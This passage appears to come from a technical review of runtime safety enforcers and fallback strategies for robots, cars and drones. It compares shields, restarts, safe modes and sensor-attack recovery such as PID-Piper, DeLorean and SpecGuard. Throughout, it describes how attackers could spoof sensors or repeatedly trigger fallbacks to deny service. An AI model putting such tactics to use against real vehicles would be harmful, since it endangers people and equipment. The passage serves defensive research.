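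If the minimum speed is removed, the warehouse example has the same property, because standing still meets every restriction the designers add for safety and security. This makes safety easy to prove but leaves performance out of the constraints. An adversary who can tighten the restrictions can reduce the permitted speed to zero.

Stopping is no longer always enough when other things move. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, that speed is subtracted from the robot's speed limit. With the correct distance of 1.5 metres, the robot has to stand still. With the allowance for a false position, the limit is −0.4 metres per second, so the robot has to reverse. If there is a shelf behind it, the filter may again have no solution.

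### Shields and enforcers built from specifications

Writing a barrier function requires a formula for the machine's motion. Other safety rules concern the order of events or the system's mode, and engineers can express these in formal logic. A *shield* is an enforcer that a program generates from such a specification.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Shield Synthesis for Real*, explain the generation as a game with two players:

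1. The first player chooses the system's inputs and its outputs, which may be wrong.
2. The second player sees both and chooses corrected outputs.
3. The second player wins if the corrected outputs never break the specification.

If the second player has a strategy that always wins, that strategy becomes the shield. The game allows for any controller output, so engineers do not need to know how the controller works. This makes the shield suitable for neural networks. It should also work when an attacker has taken over the controller, provided the inputs are accurate and the attacker cannot change the shield.

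When several corrections would satisfy the specification, the shield uses the one that changes the output least. Early shields handled only true-or-false signals and measured the change by counting the signals that differed. One problem Wu and colleagues found with using this approach for physical quantities is that the shield can require impossible values. In one of their examples, an engine's fuel-mixture error must stay below 0.2 in one mode and below 0.02 after the engine leaves that mode. A shield that treats the two limits as unrelated signals could require an error that is both above 0.2 and below 0.02. Their method removes such impossible combinations before it solves the game.

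The other problem is that some valid corrections are much worse than others. Errors of −0.19 and 0 both satisfy the limit of 0.2, but a value that jumps around could disturb the rest of the engine. The researchers add a utility function that scores the possible corrections and favours smooth ones. This explicitly accounts for some of the disruption caused by intervening, but the function only compares corrections that already satisfy the specification, so it cannot trade safety for smoothness as a slack variable can.

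In a fleet with a fixed ranking, the lowest-ranked robot might have to give way every time and never finish its route. Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each robot its own enforcer, which plans a detour when routes conflict. The priorities change during operation, and every robot gets top priority within a finite time. They prove that the maximum deviation from any robot's original behaviour grows only in proportion to the number of robots.

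With 50 robots on a 50-by-50 grid, the calculation took a few seconds per robot whenever a collision threatened. A central shield generated in advance was impractical for more than four robots on a 5-by-5 grid. A few seconds would be too slow to avoid a person who steps into the aisle, but it can work for robots that share their routes in advance.

This is one of the few designs that guarantee some progress as well as safety. It does not cover security, because it assumes that all robots have agreed on the mechanism. Each robot also stores the flags that determine its own priority, so a compromised robot could presumably keep claiming the highest priority.

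### Enforcing rules between control steps

Most of these enforcers check commands only at fixed intervals, and a car can get into danger between two checks. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a *hybrid automaton*, a model that combines modes, such as accelerating and cruising, with equations for the continuous motion in each. The enforcer predicts the motion until the next check and can suppress a command, delay it or insert one of its own.

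They demonstrated it on a simulated cruise control with a faulty controller. The car ahead drives at a constant 13.9 metres per second, and the distance must stay above 10 metres. The specification also permits acceleration only when the distance is more than 100 metres. In one 15-second run, the enforcer

- delayed a command to accelerate from 1.0 to 1.29 seconds, when the distance passed 100 metres,
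- inserted a command to hold the speed at 5.22 seconds, when the distance fell below 100 metres again,
- suppressed another command to accelerate at 9 seconds,
- inserted a command to slow down at 10.67 seconds, at a distance of 70 metres.

Without the enforcer, the same commands brought the car closer than 10 metres, but with it the car was still 55.6 metres behind at the end of the run. (The published trace lists 9.15 metres at 7 seconds, but the neighbouring values show this should be about 90.) The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per event on average, which is short compared with the one-second interval between commands.

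The method guarantees that the enforcer leaves a command alone if it satisfies the specification, but the enforcer can still intervene when safety does not require it. At 70 metres, the car was travelling at 19.4 metres per second. By the paper's formula, which assumes braking at up to 6 metres per second squared, it could have been travelling at about 30 metres per second and still kept its distance. The enforcer intervened early because the specification contained cautious thresholds, which no method of generating enforcers can correct.

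Sarwar and colleagues also give a condition for when enforcement is possible. Every permitted state must have some action that leads to another permitted state, which is the same idea as a recoverable set. If the specification doesn't meet this condition, the enforcer can run out of safe commands. The method covers only rules that forbid something bad. Sarwar and colleagues leave noisy sensors, adversaries, and rules that require something good to happen eventually, such as reaching a destination, to future work.

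### What each approach guarantees

The approaches differ most when the requirements cannot all hold:

| Approach | What it guarantees | What happens in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | The highest-ranked active intervention takes effect | Lower-ranked requirements may fail completely |
| Hard constraints | Every command meets all the constraints, if such a command exists | There is no command, so the system needs a separate fallback |
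| Weights | There is always a command within the machine's physical limits | Any requirement with slack may fail to some degree |

All three guarantees depend on correct measurements, or on a sufficient allowance for false ones. Designers can also combine the approaches. For example, the filter in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations* gives the safety constraint some slack but keeps the motor limits hard, because the motors cannot exceed them.

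A ranking is the easiest of the three for outsiders to discuss, because they can read it without knowing any mathematics. The designers of the F-16's collision avoidance system turned their ranking into rules. The system must not take over during landing or refuelling, or when a component it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, select the level of protection and switch the system off. The pilot, who bears the consequences, therefore decides some of the priorities.

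With weights, the same decision can be hidden in a configuration file. An engineer who lowers a penalty from 3 to 1 to make a robot drive less hesitantly may not realise that the robot now loses twice as much protection against a false position. Regulators and customers are even less likely to notice. Publishing the largest slack that a filter may use, and its equivalent in metres, would make the choice much easier to judge.

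An attacker can exploit any of these orders. If safety always comes first, the attacker can stop the machine by faking a hazard. Faking the machine's position can cause a collision if the minimum speed comes first. Weights that depend on the situation may be harder to exploit, but only if the attacker cannot falsify the data that determine them.

### Designs that address all three aims

Few designs help with safety, security and performance at once. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) present one for industrial plants in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*. An enforcer runs on separate hardware between each controller and the machinery. It suppresses wrong commands sent by malware in the controller and supplies necessary commands that the malware withholds. The researchers prove that the enforced system always satisfies the specification, that correct behaviour passes unchanged,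 and that the enforcer never causes a deadlock. They tested the design against five kinds of malware on a simulated water-treatment plant.

Freedom from deadlock rules out one way for malware to use the enforcer to cause a denial of service, but it does not guarantee that the plant works efficiently. The threat model also excludes attacks that alter sensor signals inside the sensors or on the network, so a false reading of the water level could still make the enforcer permit the wrong command.

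The safety filters of Tan and colleagues cover that gap when only a limited number of sensors are false and a safe command exists. Al-Eryani's theorem comes closest to treating safety, security and performance together, but an attacker can still trigger the backup with a real danger. SpecGuard, a recovery method for vehicles under sensor attack, is designed to keep the vehicle following its mission's rules after an attack has begun.

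None of these designs guarantees a minimum level of performance against an attacker who can choose between causing an accident and forcing a stop. Such a guarantee is difficult because, when performance is a hard constraint, like the minimum speed in the warehouse example, there may be no safe command that satisfies it. The monitor then needs a fallback that does not follow from the constraints.

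## What the fallback does: stopping, reduced operation and recovery

After a monitor intervenes, the machine can respond in many ways, from braking immediately to finishing its trip using estimated sensor data. The table lists five responses, starting with the one that preserves the least service.

| Response | What it protects | What it costs | If an adversary keeps provoking it |
|---|---|---|---|
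| Immediate stop | People and objects ahead | The trip, and sometimes the traffic behind | The machine stays where it is |
| Stop in a safer place | The surrounding traffic as well | The trip, and some driving on doubtful data | The machine never arrives but blocks less |
| Reduced functions | Against misuse of the most dangerous functions | Speed and convenience | The machine is always slow or always in the garage |
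| Restart | The software, by removing an intruder | Seconds without the primary controller | The backup controller does most of the work |
| Continuing on reconstructed data | The mission | Processor time, battery and accuracy | Estimation errors and battery use grow |

### Stopping on the spot or in a safer place

An immediate stop requires few working components. A warehouse robot can brake even with a blinded camera and a broken network link. But a car that stops immediately may be left in a traffic lane, as the taxis in Wuhan were. A drone has no real equivalent to braking to a stop. It can hover, which uses battery power and requires a reliable position estimate, or land on whatever is below it.

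Driving to a safer place also protects other road users, but the car has to rely for longer on the sensors, steering and software that may have caused the alarm. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in 5 seconds if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, but it needs 20 seconds to reach a lay-by 300 metres ahead at an average of 15 metres per second.

In vehicle rules, a *minimal risk condition* is a stable state, normally a standstill, that an automated vehicle reaches when it cannot or should not finish its trip. The *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the driving that brings it to that state.

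On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable safety risk. They must also have a safety management system and monitor and report on vehicles in service. The vehicles covered include cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

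The regulation is not yet binding. According to the official notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received draft regulation No. 185 on July 28, and countries have six months from the notification to object. It therefore cannot count as adopted before late January 2027.

In May 2026, a drafting proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one annex table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", and the final version in June amended the fallback requirements again. "Mitigated" is a weaker claim than "minimal" and a more accurate one, because stopping in the lane may be the best option on a quiet street but one of the worst on a level crossing.

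A requirement to avoid unreasonable safety risk also leaves availability largely up to the manufacturer. A fleet that stopped far too often could in principle meet the requirement, as long as every stop was harmless.

### Safe mode: limiting a car after a break-in

Many cars can already keep running with fewer functions. If the engine overheats or the transmission fails, *limp mode* may cap the speed or hold the car in second gear so that the driver can get home. *Vehicle Safe-Mode* (Dagan, Marchetti and colleagues, 2017) proposed using the same mechanism after a cyberattack.

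Their design adds a safe-mode manager, which receives alerts from an intrusion detector and tells the car's other control units how to react. It comes in two versions:

- In *transparent mode*, the manager sends the messages that already put the units into limp mode, such as a report of an overheated engine. The car needs no modification, and the manager can be a device that plugs into the diagnostic port.
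- In *extended mode*, the units get new software, so the response can suit the attack. They might ignore all non-critical messages, restart one unit, cut off part of the network, or start authenticating messages, which would take too much capacity to do all the time.

The manager chooses the response from a grid that combines the severity of the alert with the car's current motion. A response based on the alert alone could do more harm than the attack. For example, switching off the electronic stability control might be reasonable at low speed on a straight road, but it could cause a crash in a fast bend.

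Leaving safe mode is a security decision too. After a minor alert, the manager can restore the functions itself. After a more serious one, the driver has to approve this, which makes it harder for the attacker to end safe mode during the attack. After a major attack, the car has to go to an authorised garage.

Dagan and colleagues accept that the detector will raise false alarms, but argue that these may be tolerable because a missed attack leaves a fully functional car under malicious control, while a false alarm only limits the car temporarily. They recommend using more than one detector and choosing the threshold and recovery plan with false alarms in mind.

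This argument compares one false alarm with one missed attack, but false alarms can outnumber attacks by thousands to one. If a severe false alarm also meant a trip to the garage, many owners would presumably unplug the device.

The proposal's weakest point is that it treats an adversary who triggers safe mode on purpose as just another false alarm. Unlike noise, an attacker can repeat whatever worked. Authenticating the manager's messages would stop an attacker from forging the trigger, but the attacker could still behave suspiciously enough for the detector to raise a genuine alert. Adding a second detector would not help, because both alerts would be correct.

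Even so, the attacker gains less than from a forced stop, because the driver can still get home at low speed. Dagan and colleagues described a concept but built no prototype, so how well it works in practice is unknown. They foresaw one problem with transparent mode. The engine's control unit keeps reporting a normal temperature, which contradicts the manager's message, so the car could repeatedly enter and leave limp mode.

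### ReSecure: restarting to remove an intruder

Limiting the car's functions does not remove the intruder. *ReSecure* (Abdi Taghi Abad, Hasan and Caccamo, 2016) does so by restarting the computer that runs the primary controller and loading a clean copy of its software from read-only memory. A separate safety unit with the backup controller keeps the machine stable during the restart.

Three things can cause a restart:

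- A *watchdog timer* expires because the control software has crashed or is too busy to reset it.
- A monitoring program finds signs of an intrusion.
- A periodic timer runs out, whether or not anything seems wrong.

The periodic timer is the most interesting of these because it limits how long an intruder can stay, even if nobody detects the attack.

A restart removes malware from memory, frees resources that an attacker has exhausted, and interrupts spying that needs time to collect data. It does not fix the vulnerability that let the attacker in, recover information that has already leaked, or protect against a false GPS signal. The design assumes that sensor readings are correct and that attackers cannot reach the safety unit.

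The researchers tested the fallback on a real control computer connected to a simulated laboratory helicopter with three degrees of freedom. The helicopter counted as safe as long as its fans did not hit the surface below. A restart took at most 13 seconds, and the periodic timer ran for 120 seconds.

In one attack, malicious code copied itself until it overloaded the processor. The watchdog timer expired, and the system recovered within about 14 seconds without violating the safety condition. In another, malware quietly collected data. The monitoring program, which checked every 2 seconds, could remove it within about 15 seconds. Without that program, the malware could have stayed until the periodic timer ran out, up to two minutes later.

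Frequent restarts reduce control quality because the backup controller flies the machine during each one. With a 13-second restart and no attacks, the primary controller is absent for

- 2% of the time if the timer runs for 600 seconds,
- 10% if it runs for 120 seconds,
- 30% if it runs for 30 seconds.

Abdi Taghi Abad and colleagues choose the timer setting *T* that minimises

cost(*T*) = expected damage + *α* × expected unavailability

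where *α* states how much availability matters compared with damage. In two invented examples with the same *α*, the best setting was 103 seconds when attackers needed longer to return and were quicker to detect, and 30 seconds in the opposite case. The formula makes the trade-off between security and performance unusually explicit. But designers have to supply the probability that an attacker breaks in within a given time, and for an unknown weakness nobody has that number. The researchers also did not measure how much worse the helicopter flew under the backup controller, so the cost of an absent primary controller remains abstract.

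An attacker can force the system into its fallback by repeatedly triggering restarts. If the attacker needs 60 seconds to break in again and the monitor takes another 20 to detect it, each cycle lasts 93 seconds. The primary controller runs uncompromised for 60 of those seconds, so it is unavailable 35% of the time. If the attacker needs only 5 seconds and the monitor only 2, it is unavailable 75% of the time. Better detection protects the software but does little for availability here, because each detection triggers the restart the attacker wants.

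The researchers consider such rapid attacks difficult and unlikely, and point out that the machine stays safe throughout. The safety argument is stronger, because the restart doesn't remove the weakness and an attacker who has automated the break-in can run it again. The helicopter would keep flying, but a warehouse robot whose backup can only brake would stop at every restart.

### PID-Piper: finishing the mission under attack

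Restarts deal with intruders in the software. When the sensors are under attack, the system can replace the false data instead of stopping. *PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a recovery system for drones and rovers that lets them finish their missions.

Most of these vehicles use a PID controller, which computes its correction from the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. It handles wind and ordinary noise well, since these come and go, but an attacker's false signal persists, so the controller keeps correcting for a deviation that does not exist. In one test flight, false GPS data caused position errors of at most 0.2 metres, but the drone's roll angle swung between −10 and 20 degrees.

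PID-Piper runs a neural network beside the PID controller:

1. The researchers train the network on attack-free missions to predict the PID controller's output. They choose inputs that make it less sensitive to small sensor errors.
2. In flight, the system adds up the differences between the two outputs with a cumulative-sum detector.
3. When the total passes a threshold, the network takes over.
4. When the two outputs agree again, the PID controller resumes.

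The attacker in this study can falsify GPS or motion-sensor data at any time and eavesdrop on everything the vehicle sends. The attacker cannot falsify all sensors at once, keep up a drastic manipulation indefinitely or change the software.

In simulation, PID-Piper completed 25 of 30 attacked missions (83%) with no crashes. An earlier method that replaced the sensors with simulated ones completed 4 (13%) and crashed or stalled in 11. The researchers rebuilt the earlier method because its code was not public. A mission counted as complete if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination, and PID-Piper's five failures missed by 14.5 metres on average. On two real drones and a rover, success rates were 87% to 88%, and the extra processor load averaged 6.35%. As in most of this research, the attacks used software to alter the sensor readings instead of a real transmitter.

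Dash and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero, but they count a false positive only if the mission fails as a result. Recovery started needlessly in 3 of 30 attack-free missions, a false-alarm rate of 10% by the usual definition, but all three missions succeeded.

This is a better result than zero false alarms would have been, because it shows that a good fallback keeps false alarms from doing much harm. When the researchers added recovery to SAVIOR, a detector by Quinonez and colleagues, the recovery started needlessly in 4 of 30 missions, and all four failed. SAVIOR therefore needs a high threshold, 60 degrees in these tests compared with about 18 for PID-Piper. An attacker who stayed just below the threshold could push a drone 70 metres off course with SAVIOR but only 10 metres with PID-Piper. The researchers attribute PID-Piper's lower threshold to its more accurate model.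 Harmless recoveries must help too, since false alarms are the main drawback of a low threshold.

### DeLorean: finding out which sensors are false

PID-Piper's main weakness appears when an attacker falsifies readings from more than one kind of sensor. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* while testing their own system, DeLorean, which first appeared in 2022. The table shows the percentage of simulated missions completed.

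| Kinds of sensor under attack | PID-Piper | Earlier method that discards all sensors | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 (all) | 0% | 82% | 82% |

After an alarm, the method in the middle column ignores every sensor and flies the drone using data stored before the attack. The drone rarely crashes, but the method also discards good sensor data. In one test, with two of five sensors giving false readings, the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 because it could no longer measure its altitude.

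DeLorean adds a diagnosis between the alarm and the recovery. It applies a probabilistic model to the errors in position, speed, angle and other quantities over the last few steps to work out which sensors caused them. It then disconnects only those sensors and reconstructs their values from the stored data. With one sensor under attack, missions took 2.4% longer than normal, compared with 14.5% for the method that discards everything.

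The diagnosis also helps catch false alarms before they trigger a recovery. In a simulated breeze of 15 kilometres per hour, DeLorean started a needless recovery in 1 of 20 missions, while three simpler diagnosis methods each did so in 3 or 4 of 20.

With DeLorean, a drone can finish its mission even when an attacker falsifies every sensor. No monitor can reconstruct the true state from such measurements, so DeLorean predicts it from the last trustworthy data. The prediction gets worse with time. If the estimated speed were wrong by 0.2 metres per second, for example, the position error would reach the 10-metre limit after 50 seconds. In the study, the attacker could falsify any number of sensors, but only within 200 metres of a transmitter, so the drone eventually left the affected area. An attacker who followed the drone would be a much harder test.

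The stored data must also come from before the attack. A gradual attack can go unnoticed for 15 to 18 seconds, so DeLorean keeps a history of about that length. Two attacks designed to get around this corrupted the stored data by only 2 to 3 metres, and the drone recovered.

Recovery under attack used 14% to 22% more battery on real vehicles because the motors worked harder and for longer. An attacker who cannot bring the drone down directly could still shorten its range by repeatedly triggering recovery.

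### SpecGuard: recovering within the rules

A drone can reach its destination and still have flown through restricted airspace. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) describes an earlier recovery method that saved a drone from crashing after an attack on its gyroscope but then kept it at 15 metres, below its mission's 25-metre minimum.

SpecGuard uses reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. The researchers wrote 12 mission rules in formal logic, including keeping away from obstacles, staying inside a boundary and respecting altitude limits. The reward depends on the margin by which the controller meets each rule. In tests without an attack, the controller broke none of the rules with this graded reward, but broke about a quarter of them when the reward only recorded whether each rule held.

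One controller was trained to fly the vehicle all the time and another to take over only after an alarm. Both followed the rules about equally well under attack, but the second learned four times as fast and reached a safe state three times as fast, so it was used for the remaining tests.

Under sudden attacks, SpecGuard completed 92.1% of missions. It broke a rule in 13.5% of the cases where the attack would otherwise have caused a violation, but it never broke the rules on collisions, the operating boundary or the geofence. Five earlier methods completed 37.5% to 46% of missions and broke rules in 67% to 79% of cases.

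PID-Piper and DeLorean were among those five, and their completion rates were far below those in their own papers, where the test conditions were different. SpecGuard's tests took place in simulated cities with obstacles, which DeLorean's tests excluded, and a mission counted as complete only within 5 metres of the target. A completion rate such as 83% or 93% therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the method, so rates from different papers cannot be used to rank the methods.

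The better compliance takes about 15% more processor time on a real drone, roughly twice the increase from DeLorean. Dash and colleagues also went back to assuming a weaker attacker, who fully knows the vehicle's hardware and software but can falsify only one kind of sensor at a time. In real-vehicle tests, which were limited to 20 missions per vehicle, the drone completed 90% of its missions and the rover completed all 20.

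### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The newer systems mostly try to avoid depending on a single alarm. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) removes the switch. Its controller runs all the time and bases its commands on an internal estimate of the drone's state that attacks should barely affect. The researchers first trained the controller in simulation with full knowledge of each attack, then trained a second network to produce the same estimate from the drone's recent history alone.

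ARMOR completed 88% of simulated missions with one sensor under attack and never crashed. When two sensors were attacked together and the attacks included kinds missing from its training, it completed 50% to 55% of missions and crashed in up to 10%. ARMOR has no alarm, so an attacker cannot provoke a handover and there is no detection delay. However, it lacks a separate backup controller, and the researchers leave safety guarantees to future work.

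*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) keeps the detector but interprets its alerts probabilistically, so a single alert need not determine the response. It reports the largest gains under long attacks and attacks on several sensors, which are the hardest conditions for prediction-based methods. The method has so far been tested only on a simulated rod on a cart.

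Even if the controller issues a correct command, an attacker who can change the drone's memory may overwrite it before it reaches the motors. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) addresses this by placing a small learned monitor between the controller and the motors, which adjusts each command towards what the controller would have sent.

In simulation, drones with ASGARD completed 95% of missions without crashing when the attacker changed one of four commands. When the attacker changed all four, they completed 67% and crashed in 10%. ARMOR, which has no protection for the commands, completed about 50% of missions in the first case and none in the second, so its sensor defenses evidently do not stop these attacks. ASGARD does not address sensor attacks, and it assumes that read-only memory keeps the attacker from reaching the monitor itself.

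### Stopping against continuing

Recovery is risky because it keeps a compromised machine moving. If the diagnosis is wrong, the drone keeps flying on the basis of that error, possibly over people. The recovery controllers add to the risk. Simplex relies on a backup controller that engineers have verified, but PID-Piper, SpecGuard and ARMOR all recover with neural networks, and the evidence for their safety comes from tests. A stop is much easier to verify than this kind of recovery.

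Stopping can also be dangerous, or can be what the attacker wants. In the DeLorean paper, Dash and colleagues point out that a drone that lands as soon as it detects an attack may come down in a hazardous place or in the attacker's hands. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) is motivated by the loss of a US RQ-170 drone, which Iran's government claims to have brought down with a cyberattack.

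False alarms strengthen the case for continuing the flight. If one flight in 1,000 is under attack and needless recoveries occur at the 10% rate seen in the PID-Piper tests, a drone that lands at every alarm will abandon about 100 flights for nothing, while one that recovers and continues may lose hardly any of them. The 10% rate comes from only 30 missions, but the conclusion would be much the same at 2%.

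The systems that reconstruct sensor data all assume that nobody has tampered with the recovery program, so this fallback fails when an attacker controls that program. A restart, or a brake on separate hardware, is then the better response. Because the choice of response depends on whether an attack comes through the sensors or the computer, this is worth finding out even when the monitor cannot tell a fault from an attack.

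During a sensor attack, the choice between stopping and continuing on reconstructed data depends on how dangerous it is to stop at that point and how long the data will remain accurate enough to use. A warehouse robot can nearly always stand still, so it has little reason to drive on estimates. A drone over a river has a strong reason to keep flying on them because it has nowhere safe to land.

The fallback can also do something between landing at once and finishing the mission. The recovery method in the 2025 drone paper aims only to return the drone to a safe altitude. A drone could likewise use its estimates just to reach a good landing place. With the illustrative error of 0.2 metres per second, it would reach a site 30 seconds away to within 6 metres. After two minutes the position error would be 24 metres, and landing sooner on worse ground may be safer.
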